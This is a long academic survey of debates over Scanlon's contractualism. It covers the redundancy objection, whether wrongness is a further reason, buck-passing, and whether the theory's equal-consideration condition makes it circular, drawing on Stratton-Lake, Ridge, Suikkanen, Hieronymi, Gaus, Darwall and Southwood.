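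Philosophers still disagree about what kind of claim Scanlon is left with. In *Contractualism as Meta-Ethics*, Cullity and Southwood (2025) ask how a contractualist "account of wrongness" could explain why wrongness gives people reasons if it no longer identifies wrongness with a property. They distinguish four possibilities, find problems with three, and develop the fourth, but conclude that even the fourth does not vindicate the thesis that acts are wrong when and because unrejectable principles rule them out.

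The distinction between being wrong and making wrong answers critics who think Scanlon overlooks the baby's suffering or treats rejectability as a rival to it. But it answers the whole explanatory charge only if wrongness consists in being unjustifiable, at least within what people owe to each other. Thomson has no reason to accept this claim just because it would make the theory coherent. As Hieronymi notes, Scanlon supports it largely by its answer to the question of acceptance, which is that people have a distinctive reason to avoid acting in ways they could not justify to others. His reply to Thomson therefore relies on that reason existing in addition to the reasons the baby's suffering already provides.

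## Whether an act's being wrong is a further reason not to do it

In the 1998 book Scanlon held that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason not to do it. McNaughton and Rawling (2003), in *Can Scanlon avoid redundancy by passing the buck?*, quote his view that this reason is sufficient "(almost?) no matter what other considerations there might be in its favour". Critics ask what this further reason adds. A torturer who can see that his victim is in agony already has sufficient reason to stop and hardly seems to need the further thought that he is doing wrong.

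The name "motivational redundancy" is slightly misleading, because the dispute is about what reasons people have, not what moves them. Suikkanen (2005) points out in *Contractualist Account of Reasons for Being Moral Defended* that people keep their promises out of habit, from fear of resentment, or because their parents taught them to. Scanlon wants to know which considerations are good reasons for acting morally and how strong those reasons are, and we couldn't learn this from a list of people's motives.

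### Stratton-Lake's way out

The simplest response is to give up the claim that wrongness provides a reason. Stratton-Lake (2003), who is sympathetic to Scanlon's theory, recommends this in *Scanlon's contractualism and the redundancy objection*. He thinks most critics mistakenly treat rejectability as what makes acts wrong, when Scanlon offers it as what wrongness is. But he also thinks Scanlon remains open to the objection as long as Scanlon counts wrongness as a reason.

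His argument, which McNaughton and Rawling reproduce, starts from two statements that Scanlon would accept:

- The cruelty of torturing others for fun makes it wrong, and gives people a reason not to do it.
- The wrongness of torturing others for fun gives people a reason not to do it.

In 1998 Scanlon identified being wrong with being something that only rejectable principles permit. Stratton-Lake therefore replaces "wrong" in both statements:

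- The cruelty of torturing others for fun gives people a reason to reject principles that permit it, and a reason not to do it.
- The fact that principles permitting such torture are ones others could reasonably reject gives people a reason not to do it.

A critic can accept that the cruelty of torture is a reason not to torture, but deny that the rejectability of principles permitting it is a further reason. Stratton-Lake advises Scanlon to agree. Scanlon can still say that the cruelty makes torture wrong by giving people reason to reject principles that permit it. He would only have to stop saying that its wrongness is another reason against it, and then there would be no extra reason for a critic to call redundant.

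Scanlon already treats goodness in much this way. If a hotel is good because it is quiet and cheap, the quiet and the price are reasons to stay there, and its being good is not a third reason. To call the hotel good is to say that it has features that give people such reasons. Scanlon calls this a buck-passing account, since other features, rather than goodness itself, provide the reasons. A buck-passing account of wrongness would likewise hold that to call an act wrong is to say that there are sufficient moral reasons not to do it.

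Stratton-Lake told McNaughton and Rawling that he wants Scanlon only to stop treating wrongness as a reason, not to adopt the full buck-passing account. They reject both claims about wrongness, but they also doubt that Scanlon can accept the first without the second. Their doubt is understandable, because Scanlon thinks an act's being wrong must be closely connected to people's having reason not to do it. If wrongness doesn't provide that reason, the obvious alternative is that to call an act wrong is to say that there is such a reason.

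Stratton-Lake's defence of Scanlon's account of wrongness gives up the best reason for believing it. Scanlon's main argument for the account is that it gives an appealing answer to the question "What reason is there to avoid wrongdoing as such?" But as Hieronymi explains, someone who accepts a buck-passing account has to answer that there is no such reason, only the particular reasons against particular wrong acts.

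He could reply that the theory still explains which reasons are moral. Suppose a man decides not to stamp on a stranger's foot because it would hurt her and because it would scuff his shoes. Both are reasons, but only her pain gives anyone a ground for rejecting a principle that permits foot-stamping. On Suikkanen's account of the proposal, this makes her pain a moral reason against the act. But it doesn't explain why the man should give moral reasons priority over reasons to do with his shoes, which is part of what Scanlon asks when he raises the question of acceptance.

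### Whistling and murder for hire

McNaughton and Rawling have two complaints about the proposal. One concerns Stratton-Lake's talk of principles that permit an act. They find four possible meanings for this, three of which give absurd results.

| An act is wrong if and only if ... | Result |
|---|---|
| people could reasonably reject every principle that permits it | Murder for hire is not wrong |
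| people could reasonably reject every principle that permits it, because the principle permits it | Murder for hire is not wrong |
| people could reasonably reject some principle that permits it | Telling the truth is wrong |
| people could reasonably reject some principle that permits it, because the principle permits it | Murder for hire is wrong and telling the truth is not |

The result about murder for hire comes from a principle that bans gratuitous torture and nothing else. No one could reasonably reject this principle, yet it permits murder for hire in the sense that it doesn't forbid it. So if an act is wrong only when every principle permitting it can be reasonably rejected, murder for hire isn't wrong.

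If an act is wrong whenever some reasonably rejectable principle permits it, then telling the truth is wrong, because a ban on gratuitous whistling permits it and people could reasonably reject that ban. On the remaining reading, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject a principle *for permitting* it. This avoids the result about telling the truth, because nobody would reject the ban on whistling for permitting people to tell the truth. Murder for hire is still wrong on this reading, because people could reasonably reject the principle "murder for hire is acceptable" for permitting murder for hire.

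The same examples raise a problem for the rewritten statements about torture. The ban on whistling permits torture too, but the cruelty of torture gives nobody a reason to reject the ban. The fact that a silly rule about whistling permits torture is also not a reason against torture.

Stratton-Lake replied in *Scanlon, permissions, and redundancy* (2003) by adding the missing words to Scanlon's principle, so that certain acts are wrong if the principles that permit them are reasonably rejectable *because* they permit such acts. The ban on whistling then has no bearing on whether torture is wrong. This repair seems fair, and McNaughton and Rawling had themselves suggested that Scanlon probably intended something like it.

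The counterexamples also count a principle's silence as permission, which doesn't fit well with Scanlon's idea that principles are claims about which reasons are sufficient. A ban on torture, for example, leaves open whether a large fee is a sufficient reason to kill someone. If a principle permits only what it positively allows, people could reasonably reject every principle that permits murder for hire, so even the simplest reading gets that case right. The reading that mentions only some principle would still need the words "because it permits it", since people could reasonably reject a principle that allowed both truth-telling and torture.

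McNaughton and Rawling prefer to say that an act is wrong if and only if some principle that no one could reasonably reject forbids it, but they think the redundancy objection holds on any of these wordings.

### Is a principle basic, or does it rest on reasons?

Their more serious complaint is a dilemma. Suppose that a principle no one could reasonably reject forbids an act:

1. The principle is either basic or rests on further reasons.
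2. If it is basic, the principle itself gives people sufficient moral reason not to do the act.
3. If it rests on further reasons, those reasons are sufficient moral reason not to do the act.
4. In neither case does it add anything to say that no one could reasonably reject the principle.

McNaughton and Rawling think the redundancy objection still holds if an act's wrongness is not a further reason against it. If to call torture wrong is only to say that there is sufficient reason not to torture, Scanlon's talk of principles is just a "prolix way of saying" the same thing. The cruelty of torture is a reason not to torture as well as a reason not to reject a principle forbidding it, so they can't see what mentioning principles adds.

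A contractualist can dismiss the possibility that the principle is basic, because nobody can tell whether a principle is rejectable without comparing the reasons for and against it. Every principle that passes Scanlon's test therefore rests on reasons, and the dilemma depends entirely on the claim that these are the same as the reasons against the act.

McNaughton and Rawling support this claim only with the example of torture, where it looks obvious. But they state it in terms of reasons for "us", which hides a difference between the people involved. The victim has reason to reject a principle that permits torture, whereas the torturer needs a reason to stop. Her reason and his may turn out to be the same, but that needs an argument.

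### From the victim's reason to the torturer's

In *Contractualism and the new and improved redundancy objection*, Ridge (2003) uses this difference to defend Scanlon. Two years earlier, he had stressed that people's reasons for rejecting principles must be agent-relative, meaning that they refer back to the person who has them. He conceded that the critics might be right if these reasons had to be agent-neutral. If a victim objected that "there would be pain", that fact would give the torturer as much reason to stop as it gives her to object, and nobody would need to mention principles. But her actual objection is "I would be in pain", which isn't true of the torturer.

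Suikkanen gives a sketch of the resulting argument, which we can set out as follows:

1. The torturer's reason for torturing is that he would enjoy it.
2. The victim's reason for rejecting any principle that permits the torture is that she would suffer it.
3. Her reason refers to her own suffering. The torturer will not suffer, so he doesn't have this reason.
4. Something must therefore explain how her reason comes to bear on what he should do.
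5. People have reason to act in ways they can justify to others.
6. The torturer cannot justify the torture to his victim. Her objection to permitting it is stronger than his objection to forbidding it, since torture is terrible to undergo and he can have fun in other ways.
7. The torturer therefore has a reason to stop, which he has because he owes his victim a justification.

If this is right, the fact that the torture is unjustifiable turns her reason for objecting into his reason for stopping, and Scanlon does not need Stratton-Lake's concession.

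The argument depends mostly on the claim that people have reason to act justifiably. Suikkanen develops this claim with two considerations. If the torturer followed a principle no one could reasonably reject, he would acknowledge his victim as a person who can assess reasons for herself, and not just a source of amusement. Ignoring such principles also shows everyone else that he is unwilling to live with them on mutually acceptable terms, and so cuts him off from them.

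Suikkanen also suggests why many people find the argument unnecessary. Hardly anyone can imagine deliberating about whether to torture someone for fun. The torture seems so plainly out of the question that we don't ask how one person's agony gives another person a reason. To assess the argument, we have to consider the torturer's point of view.

### The reason everyone has to reduce suffering

Suikkanen himself raises an objection to the argument that applies even if we consider only the torturer's reasons. The torturer does not have the reason "I would be in pain", but he may have the reason "she would be in pain". We think it is rational to give money to organizations that try to prevent torture in distant countries, which suggests that everyone has an agent-neutral reason to reduce suffering. The torturer is in an excellent position to act on this reason because he can simply stop.

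Scanlon accepts that people have reason to prevent pain, so it is hard for his defenders to deny that the torturer has this reason. If he does have it and it is sufficient, he doesn't need the thought that he owes his victim a justification.

One reply is that the agent-neutral reason is surprisingly weak. Suikkanen, following the philosopher Joshua Gert, observes that while it is rational to give to a charity that reduces torture, it seems at least as rational to spend the money on a film. If seeing a film can be as rational as acting on this reason, perhaps torturing someone for fun can be too, unless the wrongness of torture adds a further reason against it.

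But the comparison makes the agent-neutral reason seem weaker than it is. Donating the price of a cinema ticket makes very little difference to how much torture there is, and the donor may not be confident that it makes any. Suppose a man on his way to the cinema could end a stranger's torture by pressing a button. Walking past the button to see the film would no longer seem just as rational as pressing it. The torturer's position is much more like this man's than like the donor's.

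A different case better shows that the agent-neutral reason isn't the torturer's only reason to stop. Suppose he learns that two other people will be tortured just as badly elsewhere unless he carries on. If his only reason to stop were that suffering is bad whoever has it, he would now have more reason to continue than to stop. Most people would say that he still has a strong reason to stop because of what he is doing to the woman in front of him.

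Ridge can explain this by saying that the torturer owes his victim a justification, provided that she could reasonably reject a principle that lets people torture one person to spare two. But a critic can explain it more briefly by saying that the torturer has reason not to hurt people himself. This reason is agent-relative, since it refers back to him, and it can be stated without mentioning principles. So Ridge is right that we can't infer the torturer's reason from the victim's alone, and that the badness of pain in general doesn't fully account for it. But he hasn't shown that only the need for justification could explain the rest.

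### Victims who cannot ask for a justification

Thomson's own example was about babies, and Suikkanen admits that the argument doesn't readily extend to them. A baby cannot demand or assess a justification. Several philosophers, including Macleod, have argued that it makes little sense to ground the reason not to hurt someone in a justification she couldn't understand.

Suikkanen offers two replies. The baby will grow into an adult, and it makes sense to consider now what we could justify to that adult. We can also imagine, as Scanlon did in 1998, a trustee who asks for a justification on the baby's behalf.

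The appeal to the future adult fails in the case Thomson described. As Hieronymi quotes her, she wrote of torturing babies *to death*, so there will be no adult to look back on what happened. It would also be strange if the torturer had less reason to stop when the baby had a fatal illness.

A trustee can cite the baby's pain to show that the torture is wrong, but she is less help in explaining the torturer's reason not to do it. Suikkanen said that by acting justifiably the torturer would acknowledge his victim as someone able to assess reasons, but a baby can't assess reasons, and appointing a trustee doesn't change that. The torturer's relation to everyone else still gives him a reason to stop, since they will rightly regard him as someone unwilling to live with them on acceptable terms. But this reason concerns how he stands with other adults, and surely his main reason is what he is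 doing to the baby.

For the torture of babies, then, Stratton-Lake's position is more natural than Ridge's. The baby's pain is the reason not to torture it, and when we call the torture wrong, we say something about that reason without adding to it.

### Drunk driving

Both sides so far have mostly discussed acts that hurt someone, which Suikkanen thinks has made the critics' case look stronger than it is. The critics assume that any reason to reject a principle permitting an act is also a reason not to do the act. His counterexample is a man who drives home drunk and harms no one.

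Someone who drives drunk without injuring anyone still acts wrongly, and people resent drivers who do it. Many people would be injured or killed if drunk driving were generally permitted, so people could reject a principle that permits it. But no one is injured on this drive, so injury can't be the reason against it. Suikkanen concludes that the reason must come from the wrongness of drunk driving, so wrongness sometimes gives people a reason they would otherwise lack.

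A critic will answer that the drive was dangerous even though it turned out well. When the man started the car, he risked killing someone, and that was a reason not to drive regardless of which principles people could reject. This answer seems right for an ordinary drunk driver on an ordinary road. To meet it, we need an example of a drive that is wrong but not dangerous.

Suppose the road really is empty because a landslide has closed it at both ends, and the man, who lives between the closures, knows this. If he puts nobody else at risk, it isn't clear that he wrongs anyone, so the example no longer helps Suikkanen.

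Now suppose that the road is open but happens to be deserted that night, and the man tells himself, correctly, that nobody will be about. His driving would endanger no one. Other people still have strong reason to reject a principle that lets drunk drivers decide for themselves when a road is safe, because drunk people are bad at deciding this. An unrejectable principle therefore forbids him to drive. A critic who thinks the risk explains the man's reason not to drive has to appeal to the risk as it would appear to someone who didn't know the road was deserted. That may be enough, since what people have reason to do often depends on what they can be confident about, and a drunk man can't be very confident that a road is empty.

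Parfit's polluters give Suikkanen a clearer case. Each act of pollution takes only seconds from another person's life, which is at most a weak reason against it, even if everyone is certain of the facts. But that person could reject a principle permitting such acts because of the total they would lose if everyone were allowed to pollute. A polluter therefore has sufficient reason not to pollute even once because the person could reject any principle permitting it, though the lost seconds alone would not be reason enough.

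Suikkanen anticipates the worry that this makes wrongness useful only in unusual cases. He replies that a man who tries to murder someone and fails may cause no harm, yet he had reason not to try. People could reject a principle that permits such attempts, because attempts often succeed. Suikkanen infers that the same reason must be present when a murder succeeds, since the murderer would have had it even if he had failed.

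This shows that the reason is also present in the successful murder, assuming it explains what is wrong with the failed one. But it doesn't show that the murderer needs that reason, since his victim's death is already reason enough not to kill. So wrongness may give people a reason against both polluting and killing, but one they need only in the case of pollution.

### A reason that nobody needs

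Suikkanen argues in his other 2005 paper that a reason people could do without is still a reason. If a woman always drinks orange juice for the taste, without knowing that it is healthy, its healthiness is still a reason for her to drink it. In the same way, he says, people can have reason not to act in ways they cannot justify, even when the pain they would cause already gives them sufficient reason not to.

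The comparison shows that a redundant reason can exist, which many critics overlook. But the juice's taste and its effect on health are independent, whereas torture is unjustifiable because of the pain. A closer comparison would pair the juice's healthiness with the vitamins that make it healthy. Most people wouldn't count the vitamins and the healthiness as separate reasons to drink it. Someone who counts both the pain and the unjustifiability as reasons not to torture may likewise be counting the pain twice.

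One way to avoid the double counting is Hieronymi's account of Scanlon's view, on which wrongness is a "higher-order reason". It depends on lower-order reasons such as pain, because without them nobody could reject the permissive principle, but it concerns the wrongdoer's relation to other people. Besides neglecting his victim's interests, he denies her any say in the terms on which they both live. A person can care about this even when the harm is small. For example, someone whose neighbour regularly reads her post may lose nothing by it and mind mainly that he behaves as though her objections don't matter.

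Hieronymi uses etiquette to show how an act's wrongness can be a real reason not to do it without being the most important one. Suppose a guest leaves a dinner without thanking the host. This breaches etiquette by upsetting a conventional expectation, which is a minor matter. It may also be ungrateful, which is worse. The gratitude the guest owes is usually a more important reason for saying thank you than avoiding the breach *as such*. Likewise, she says, Scanlon can agree that a baby's suffering is a more important reason not to torture it than the wrongness of doing so. She thinks someone who refrained mainly because torturing babies is wrong, in Scanlon's sense, would be "monstrous".

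This need not conflict with Scanlon's claim that wrongness is normally decisive, because a reason can be enough to settle what to do without being the most important one. If a patient has refused an operation that would very probably kill him, his refusal alone is enough to settle that the surgeon must not operate, even if the danger matters more.

The thought that one must be able to justify oneself can also seem out of place in ordinary life. Suikkanen adapts a case from Michael Stocker in which a man is afraid of hospitals and hesitates to visit his depressed friend Harry. He realizes that he couldn't justify staying at home, and goes. Harry is hurt to learn that his friend came because staying away would have been unjustifiable, rather than because Harry was ill and needed company.

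Some contractualists reply that the man's duty was to visit *out of friendship*, so that someone who went merely to do his duty would have performed a different act. Suikkanen isn't convinced, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. He prefers to look at the man's reasons. The man first thought of going because Harry was his friend and was depressed. Fear then made him hesitate, and he reflected that it would not justify staying away. Harry has no cause to resent this reflection, which treats him as someone whose point of view counts. This is convincing as long as the man still cares that Harry is depressed, but if he thought only about whether he could justify staying away, Harry's complaint would be fair.

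### What Scanlon kept

Scanlon returned to the subject in "Wrongness and Reasons: A Re-examination" (2007), which he reprinted in *Morality and Responsibility*. By then he distinguished the contractualist sense of "wrong" from a more general one, but he did not adopt the buck-passing account. According to Hieronymi, who draws on the paper, Scanlon still regards wrongness as a distinctive reason but says that a moral person "most often" won't be thinking about it. It may serve as a "backstop". For example, the friend's thought that he couldn't justify staying at home matters only once fear has made him hesitate to make the hospital visit.

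The distinction between two senses of "wrong" makes Stratton-Lake's proposal easier for Scanlon to accept. Calling an act wrong in the general sense, meaning that it mustn't be done, may just report that there is decisive reason against it, much as calling a hotel good reports that there are reasons to stay there. Scanlon could accept this and still hold that being unable to justify an act to others is one of the reasons against it. He would be passing the buck for wrongness in the general sense, but not in the contractualist sense. McNaughton and Rawling's complaint that the talk of principles is long-winded would then no longer apply, because unjustifiability would not be another name for there being sufficient reason.

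The remorse test, which also appears in the 2007 paper, supports Scanlon against the buck-passing account only if some of a wrongdoer's remorse would remain after he had regretted all the harm he did. The test depends on people having different reasons to care about different faults. A pianist who wasted her talent and a man who betrayed his friend may both feel remorse, but only the man has to face someone he couldn't justify himself to. A defender of the buck-passing account can explain this difference by pointing to the particular reasons in each case, which are the music the pianist never played and the trust the man destroyed.

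Scanlon's reaction to Singer's essay on famine included the "seemingly distinct thought" that it would be wrong not to help. Hieronymi accepts that a critic may not share Scanlon's sense of what this thought is about, and that wrongness may still seem to the critic like something more than a violation of principles no one could reject. She calls this a flat disagreement and asks such critics what they think the reason to avoid wrongdoing is instead.

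In the 2025 draft, Scanlon still insists that a person who has concluded that she morally ought to do something can go on to ask what reason she has to do it. Prichard left no room for this question because he recognized only one kind of "ought", so someone who knew what she morally ought to do already knew what she ought to do. The buck-passing account leaves little room for it either. If to call an act wrong is already to say that there is sufficient reason not to do it, it makes no sense to agree that the act is wrong and then ask whether there is such a reason. Scanlon counts it as a strength of his view that the question makes sense, though he knows that others think it illegitimate and fear that asking it leads to scepticism.

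He also mentions a position that neither he nor Stratton-Lake holds, on which the fact that an act would be wrong is a sufficient reason not to do it and needs no further explanation. Someone who takes this position agrees with Scanlon that wrongness is a reason, but doesn't need contractualism to explain why.

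## Moral assumptions in the procedure and what the theory sets out to explain

People who apply Scanlon's test have to count everyone's personal reasons and give similar reasons the same weight. Without these conditions, the test could support almost anything. In Singer's pond case, someone who ignored the drowning person's reasons, or gave them a hundredth of the weight of the passer-by's, would find nothing wrong with a principle that lets people walk past.

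Scanlon accepts that these conditions can plausibly be called moral, so a critic can say that the theory contains moral assumptions before anyone raises an objection. He replies that this matters only if it stops the theory from explaining what he wants it to explain. This reply appears in his 2025 colloquium draft, so he may still revise it.

### When circularity is a fault

Scanlon already let some moral beliefs into the test in 1998. *Grounding Deliberative Contractualism* (Hogan 2016) quotes Scanlon granting that contractualism would be "unnecessary" if people settled conflicts by appealing to a prior notion of rightness. But he thought people could still keep some of their beliefs about rights, holding other principles fixed while they test one. In Hogan's example, people asking how much a rich country should do about a famine abroad may take for granted certain principles about respecting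 the country that receives the aid.

This doesn't help with equal consideration. People can assume that promises are binding while testing a principle of aid, and later test the principle about promises while assuming something else. They can't test equal consideration this way, because they rely on it whenever they test any principle.

Scanlon's 2025 reply is more general. He says that a starting point is objectionable only if it keeps an account from achieving its aim, so we have to ask what the aim is.

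One aim is to find out whether a particular act is wrong, and why. Suppose a journalist reads a politician's private letters, and someone argues that this was wrong because the politician has a right to privacy. The argument uses a moral notion, but it isn't circular, because it doesn't rely at any point on the claim that reading the letters was wrong. Scanlon thinks Ross's intuitionism isn't circular either, although explaining right and wrong by prima facie duties may leave a good deal unexplained.

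Answering the question of content is a more ambitious aim. The theory has to pick out factors that strike people as morally relevant, explain why obvious moral conclusions seem obvious, and fit the way people think about unclear cases. Scanlon says that insofar as contractualism does these things, it is itself a theory about which acts are wrong, and that moral claims among its starting points make it less complete but do not ruin it.

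Equal consideration need not raise Adams's worry about accounts of wrongness that already use the idea of wrongness. A returning officer can follow the instruction to count every vote once without having a view on whether citizens are equal, even if the instruction exists because others believe they are. Someone who had never thought about right and wrong could likewise follow the instruction to give similar reasons the same importance. She would have to judge which reasons are similar, but she could do that without knowing which acts are wrong.

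Elizabeth Anscombe claimed that the idea of a moral law became empty once people stopped believing in God as lawgiver. Jeremy Bentham claimed that "ought", "right" and "wrong" have a meaning only when people interpret them by the principle of utility. Scanlon thinks both were demanding an account of what gives moral standards their authority, though his own account differs from theirs.

Many ordinary moral explanations fail here. An appeal to people's right to their organs could be a good argument about what Grey may do, but if White asks why that right should count against him, the appeal only repeats the claim he is asking about.

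An appeal to equality could fail in the same way. Scanlon's defence of it goes roughly as follows:

1. An answer to the question of acceptance has to give people a reason to treat moral standards as authoritative. It can't take for granted that moral claims already have authority.
2. "Grey has a right to his organs" takes this for granted.
3. "Everyone is morally entitled to equal consideration" would take it for granted too.
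4. "Living with others on terms that take everyone's reasons equally seriously is an appealing way to live" does not, because it is a claim about what people have reason to want.
5. Equal consideration can therefore be a moral condition of the test without spoiling the answer.

### Whether the appeal is enough

The defence depends on the fourth step and on what Scanlon means by "appealing". He means that every individual has good reason to want to live this way. He can't mean that everyone likes the idea, since many people don't.

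An example from Scanlon (1998), which Darwall retells, shows how much this requires of some people. Neighbours are negotiating over water rights, and one of them, a wealthy landowner, can control the outcome. He believes he is entitled to all he has and hates to hear anyone question it. Scanlon used the case to distinguish what is reasonable from what is rational. It would not be unreasonable to propose that everybody is entitled to some minimum supply of water, but it might be irrational to say so if this enraged the landowner and left everyone worse off.

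Suppose the landowner asks why he should live with his neighbours on equal terms. He would lose water and a good deal of power, but he could face his neighbours and justify his share to them. Scanlon thinks he has good reason to want this. The landowner's indifference doesn't refute Scanlon, just as a smoker's indifference doesn't show that she has no reason to want healthy lungs.

But the landowner needs a reason that is sufficient given everything he would give up. People may be confident that he has one because they think his neighbours have as good a claim to the water as he does. If so, they are assuming the entitlement that Scanlon wanted to do without. Someone with no views about what people owe each other might well see the attraction of having neighbours who trust her and to whom she has nothing to hide. It is less clear that she would find *equal* terms decisively attractive if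 her neighbours would put up with terms slightly better for her.

Other moral theories can offer something similar. Scanlon considers Mill's argument that because each person's happiness is a good to that person, the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons". Readers usually dismiss this argument as a fallacy. Scanlon suggests reading it more charitably, as the claim that everyone has strong reason to care about the general happiness, and so to want to live by principles that maximize it. Mill described living this way as being "in unity with our fellow creatures".

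On this reading, utilitarians and contractualists both answer the question of acceptance by recommending a way of living with others. Scanlon prefers his own because he doubts that people achieve unity with each other by maximizing a sum of happiness without regard to who gets it. This is a sensible reason to give someone choosing between the two ideals. Scanlon openly says that a view about what makes an answer satisfactory is "in a broad sense a moral view". It is a view about how people have reason to live together, not about which acts are wrong.

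The fourth step therefore answers the charge of circularity, because it doesn't rely on a verdict about any act or on anybody's rights. But it doesn't give Scanlon an argument that would persuade the landowner.

### Letting each person judge by his or her own standards

Gerald Gaus tried to avoid assuming that everyone has reason to take other people's reasons into account. As Scanlon describes *The Order of Public Reason*, Gaus holds that a principle for some area of life is justifiable only if every citizen has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no principle there. Citizens judge this by their own values, which can be any that others can find intelligible.

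If some people in a mountain village proposed a rule that households must shelter stranded travellers, Gaus would look for a way to justify it to a farmer from the farmer's own outlook. The farmer might fear being stranded himself one day, or he might have a religious reason to be hospitable. Nobody has to persuade him that a traveller's reasons matter as much as his own. The rule also doesn't have to be the one he likes best, as long as he has reason to prefer it to no rule.

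The farmer may also judge the rule by moral views he already has. This would be circular in a theory of what wrongness is, since he could reject a rule for permitting wrong acts. It is less of a problem if the theory aims to find rules that people with different moral views can all accept, so Scanlon's point about aims also applies to Gaus.

Suppose that one villager never travels, needs nothing from strangers, and thinks that anyone who gets stranded deserves it. He has no reason of his own to prefer the rule to having none. According to Scanlon, Gaus has to conclude that a duty to shelter the travellers is not a moral requirement, because it is not justifiable to this one man.

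Scanlon adds that other people's reasons bear on what is justifiable to someone only if he happens to care about them or if their likely behaviour affects him. A traveller who could help or harm the villager is therefore more likely to be owed a duty than one who is penniless and alone. David Gauthier's bargaining theory has the same feature. This seems a serious drawback of assuming less, because the people such a theory leaves without a claim are often those who most need one.

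Gaus makes some moral assumptions too. He thinks that people treat each other with respect only if they justify their shared rules to each person in this way. Scanlon asks about respect for people in need of aid when others dismiss that need "simply because some people think them unworthy". Both philosophers start from the idea that people should be able to justify themselves to one another. Gaus thinks this protects the villager from demands he has no reason to accept, while Scanlon thinks it also protects the traveller.

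### Whether the theory is still a contractualist one

Gaus's theory gives the villager something like a veto, whereas in Scanlon's his refusal counts only if his reasons are sufficient. This raises the question of what is left of the contract. Tamra Frei titled an article "The Redundancy Objection, and Why Scanlon Is Not a Contractualist", and an argument Paletta quotes from her suggests one reason for the title. If an agent-neutral standard determines whose objection prevails, that standard also determines which principles are correct, and anyone who rejects a principle is only reporting the result.

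Scanlon has conceded part of this by saying that morality rests on facts about individuals' reasons and not on an agreement. If a contractualist is someone who thinks that agreement explains why acts are wrong, then Frei's title is right. Scanlon gives up little more than the name "contractualist", because he can still hold that every objection to a principle must come from some individual. But he can't use an agreement to support the requirement to treat similar reasons alike, so he can't say that it binds the landowner because the landowner would have agreed to it.

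Paletta thinks that critics often misdescribe what happens when people justify themselves to each other. He illustrates this with three ways of helping someone in pain. I might help you because your pain upsets me, because I have decided you need help whatever you want, or because you ask me to. Only in the last case do I treat you as someone who can make demands of me. Paletta thinks critics who insist that people need a neutral measure such as utility to compare objections replace this relation between two people with a spectator's view of both. His argument doesn't explain how to compare the objections, but it suggests that the equality in Scanlon's test may come from the relation between the people who use it.

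### The standing to demand a justification

Darwall develops this suggestion into a different foundation for the theory. He begins with the difference between giving someone reasons and justifying oneself *to* someone. Suppose you ask where I went on holiday because you are planning your own, and I tell you why I enjoyed camping in a certain park. I have given you reasons for my choice, but it would be ludicrous to say I had justified it to you, since neither of us thinks you had any claim to a justification. When people justify themselves to others, they acknowledge that those others have the standing to ask for a justification.

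Darwall calls this standing "second-personal authority" and thinks that everyone has it equally. He takes this equal authority to be the root idea of contractualism and to explain why the test treats people as equals. Anyone who claims more than others has to justify the claim to people with the same standing, so the landowner can't begin by assuming that his neighbours' questions count for less.

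Darwall also thinks that Scanlon's own foundation is of the wrong kind. In 1998 Scanlon based the priority of moral reasons on the value of mutual recognition, both in itself and as a part of other valuable relations such as friendship. Darwall replies that this shows only that it would be desirable for people to *regard* each other as having authority, not that they have it. He compares this to P. F. Strawson's point about blame. A manager might calm some angry customers by blaming a clerk for a delay. Calming them gives the manager a reason to blame the clerk, but it has no bearing on whether the delay was the clerk's fault.

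Something seems to be missing if the landowner treats his neighbours fairly only because that is an appealing way to live. A woman may have excellent reason to learn the piano, but nobody can demand that she learn it, and she wrongs no one if she gives up. The neighbours think they can demand their water, and Scanlon would agree. He says that people troubled by a distant famine are best understood as thinking that "we owe it to them" to do more, not just that the suffering is bad. His question of acceptance was always partly about what people can demand of others.

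Scanlon can reply that playing the piano well does not involve anyone else's demands, whereas living on mutually justifiable terms consists largely in making and answering demands. If everyone has sufficient reason to live this way, everyone has sufficient reason to accept certain demands from others as legitimate. He might add that friendship is similar. Someone who values a friendship has to treat her friend's troubles as reasons to help, and would be a poor friend if she helped only to keep the friendship going.

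The comparison with friendship fails in one respect. Someone who declines my friendship owes me none of the things that friends owe each other, but he would still owe me a good deal if he declined mutual recognition. Hogan reports a similar objection from Nicholas Southwood. On Southwood's reading, people stand in the relation of mutual recognition only when they act on principles that others could not reasonably reject. If an agent has not yet decided whether to do so, the relation does not yet exist, so it cannot explain why others are entitled to expect anything of him, and the expectation must have another source.

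Hogan thinks this misreads Scanlon, because once people see which principles they could not reasonably reject, they can see what reasons the agent has, whether or not he has made up his mind. This is a fair reply about the agent's reasons, but it does not answer Darwall's question about who may demand that he act on them.

Darwall's own position has the opposite difficulty. If the landowner asks why he should care about his neighbours' standing, and the reply is that they simply have it, he has learned no more than White learned from hearing about Grey's right. Scanlon said he was not giving this kind of answer. Darwall accepts that this authority cannot be explained from outside the standpoint of people who address demands to each other. He thinks a theory of practical reason has to establish it, and offers one in *The Second-Person Standpoint*. So Darwall has to prove something that Scanlon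 does not, but only because Scanlon relies on an attraction that some people may not feel.

### Whether anything lies deeper than reasons

Southwood's larger complaint is that Scanlon doesn't give an ultimate explanation of the moral facts, one that no further fact explains. According to a review of Southwood's *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality*, he requires this of any theory of the foundations of morality. He thinks Scanlon's theory fails both because it is circular and because it presupposes "explanatorily more fundamental considerations" from outside the contractual situation. Bocchiola (2015) quotes his related complaint that theories like Scanlon's have an "excessively substantive" conception of practical reason. He means that Scanlon builds claims about what is valuable, such as mutual recognition, into his account of what people have reason to do.

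Southwood supports the charge of circularity with a case about low wages, which Hogan recounts. Workers want to escape poverty and lead independent lives, while the chief executive of a multinational company wants to keep labour costs down. The workers' reasons seem relevant, but the executive's do not. Southwood thinks we can distinguish relevant from irrelevant reasons here only because we have already judged the situation morally.

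However, Scanlon need not dismiss the executive's reasons. He can count whatever the executive would personally lose if the company had to pay more, which is presumably far less than any one worker loses through poverty. He can therefore reach the expected verdict without first deciding that a wish for cheap labour is unworthy of attention. But he still assumes that similar losses matter equally, whether they fall on the executive or the workers, so the case again depends on equal consideration.

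Whether it matters that the theory is not fundamental depends on its aim. A chemist who says that water is H<sub>2</sub>O has explained what water is, even though physicists can explain a good deal about hydrogen and oxygen. Scanlon never claimed that the explanation ends with reasonable rejection, so he can agree with Southwood that facts about reasons are more fundamental. This would damage his theory only if the more fundamental facts were themselves about what people owe each other.

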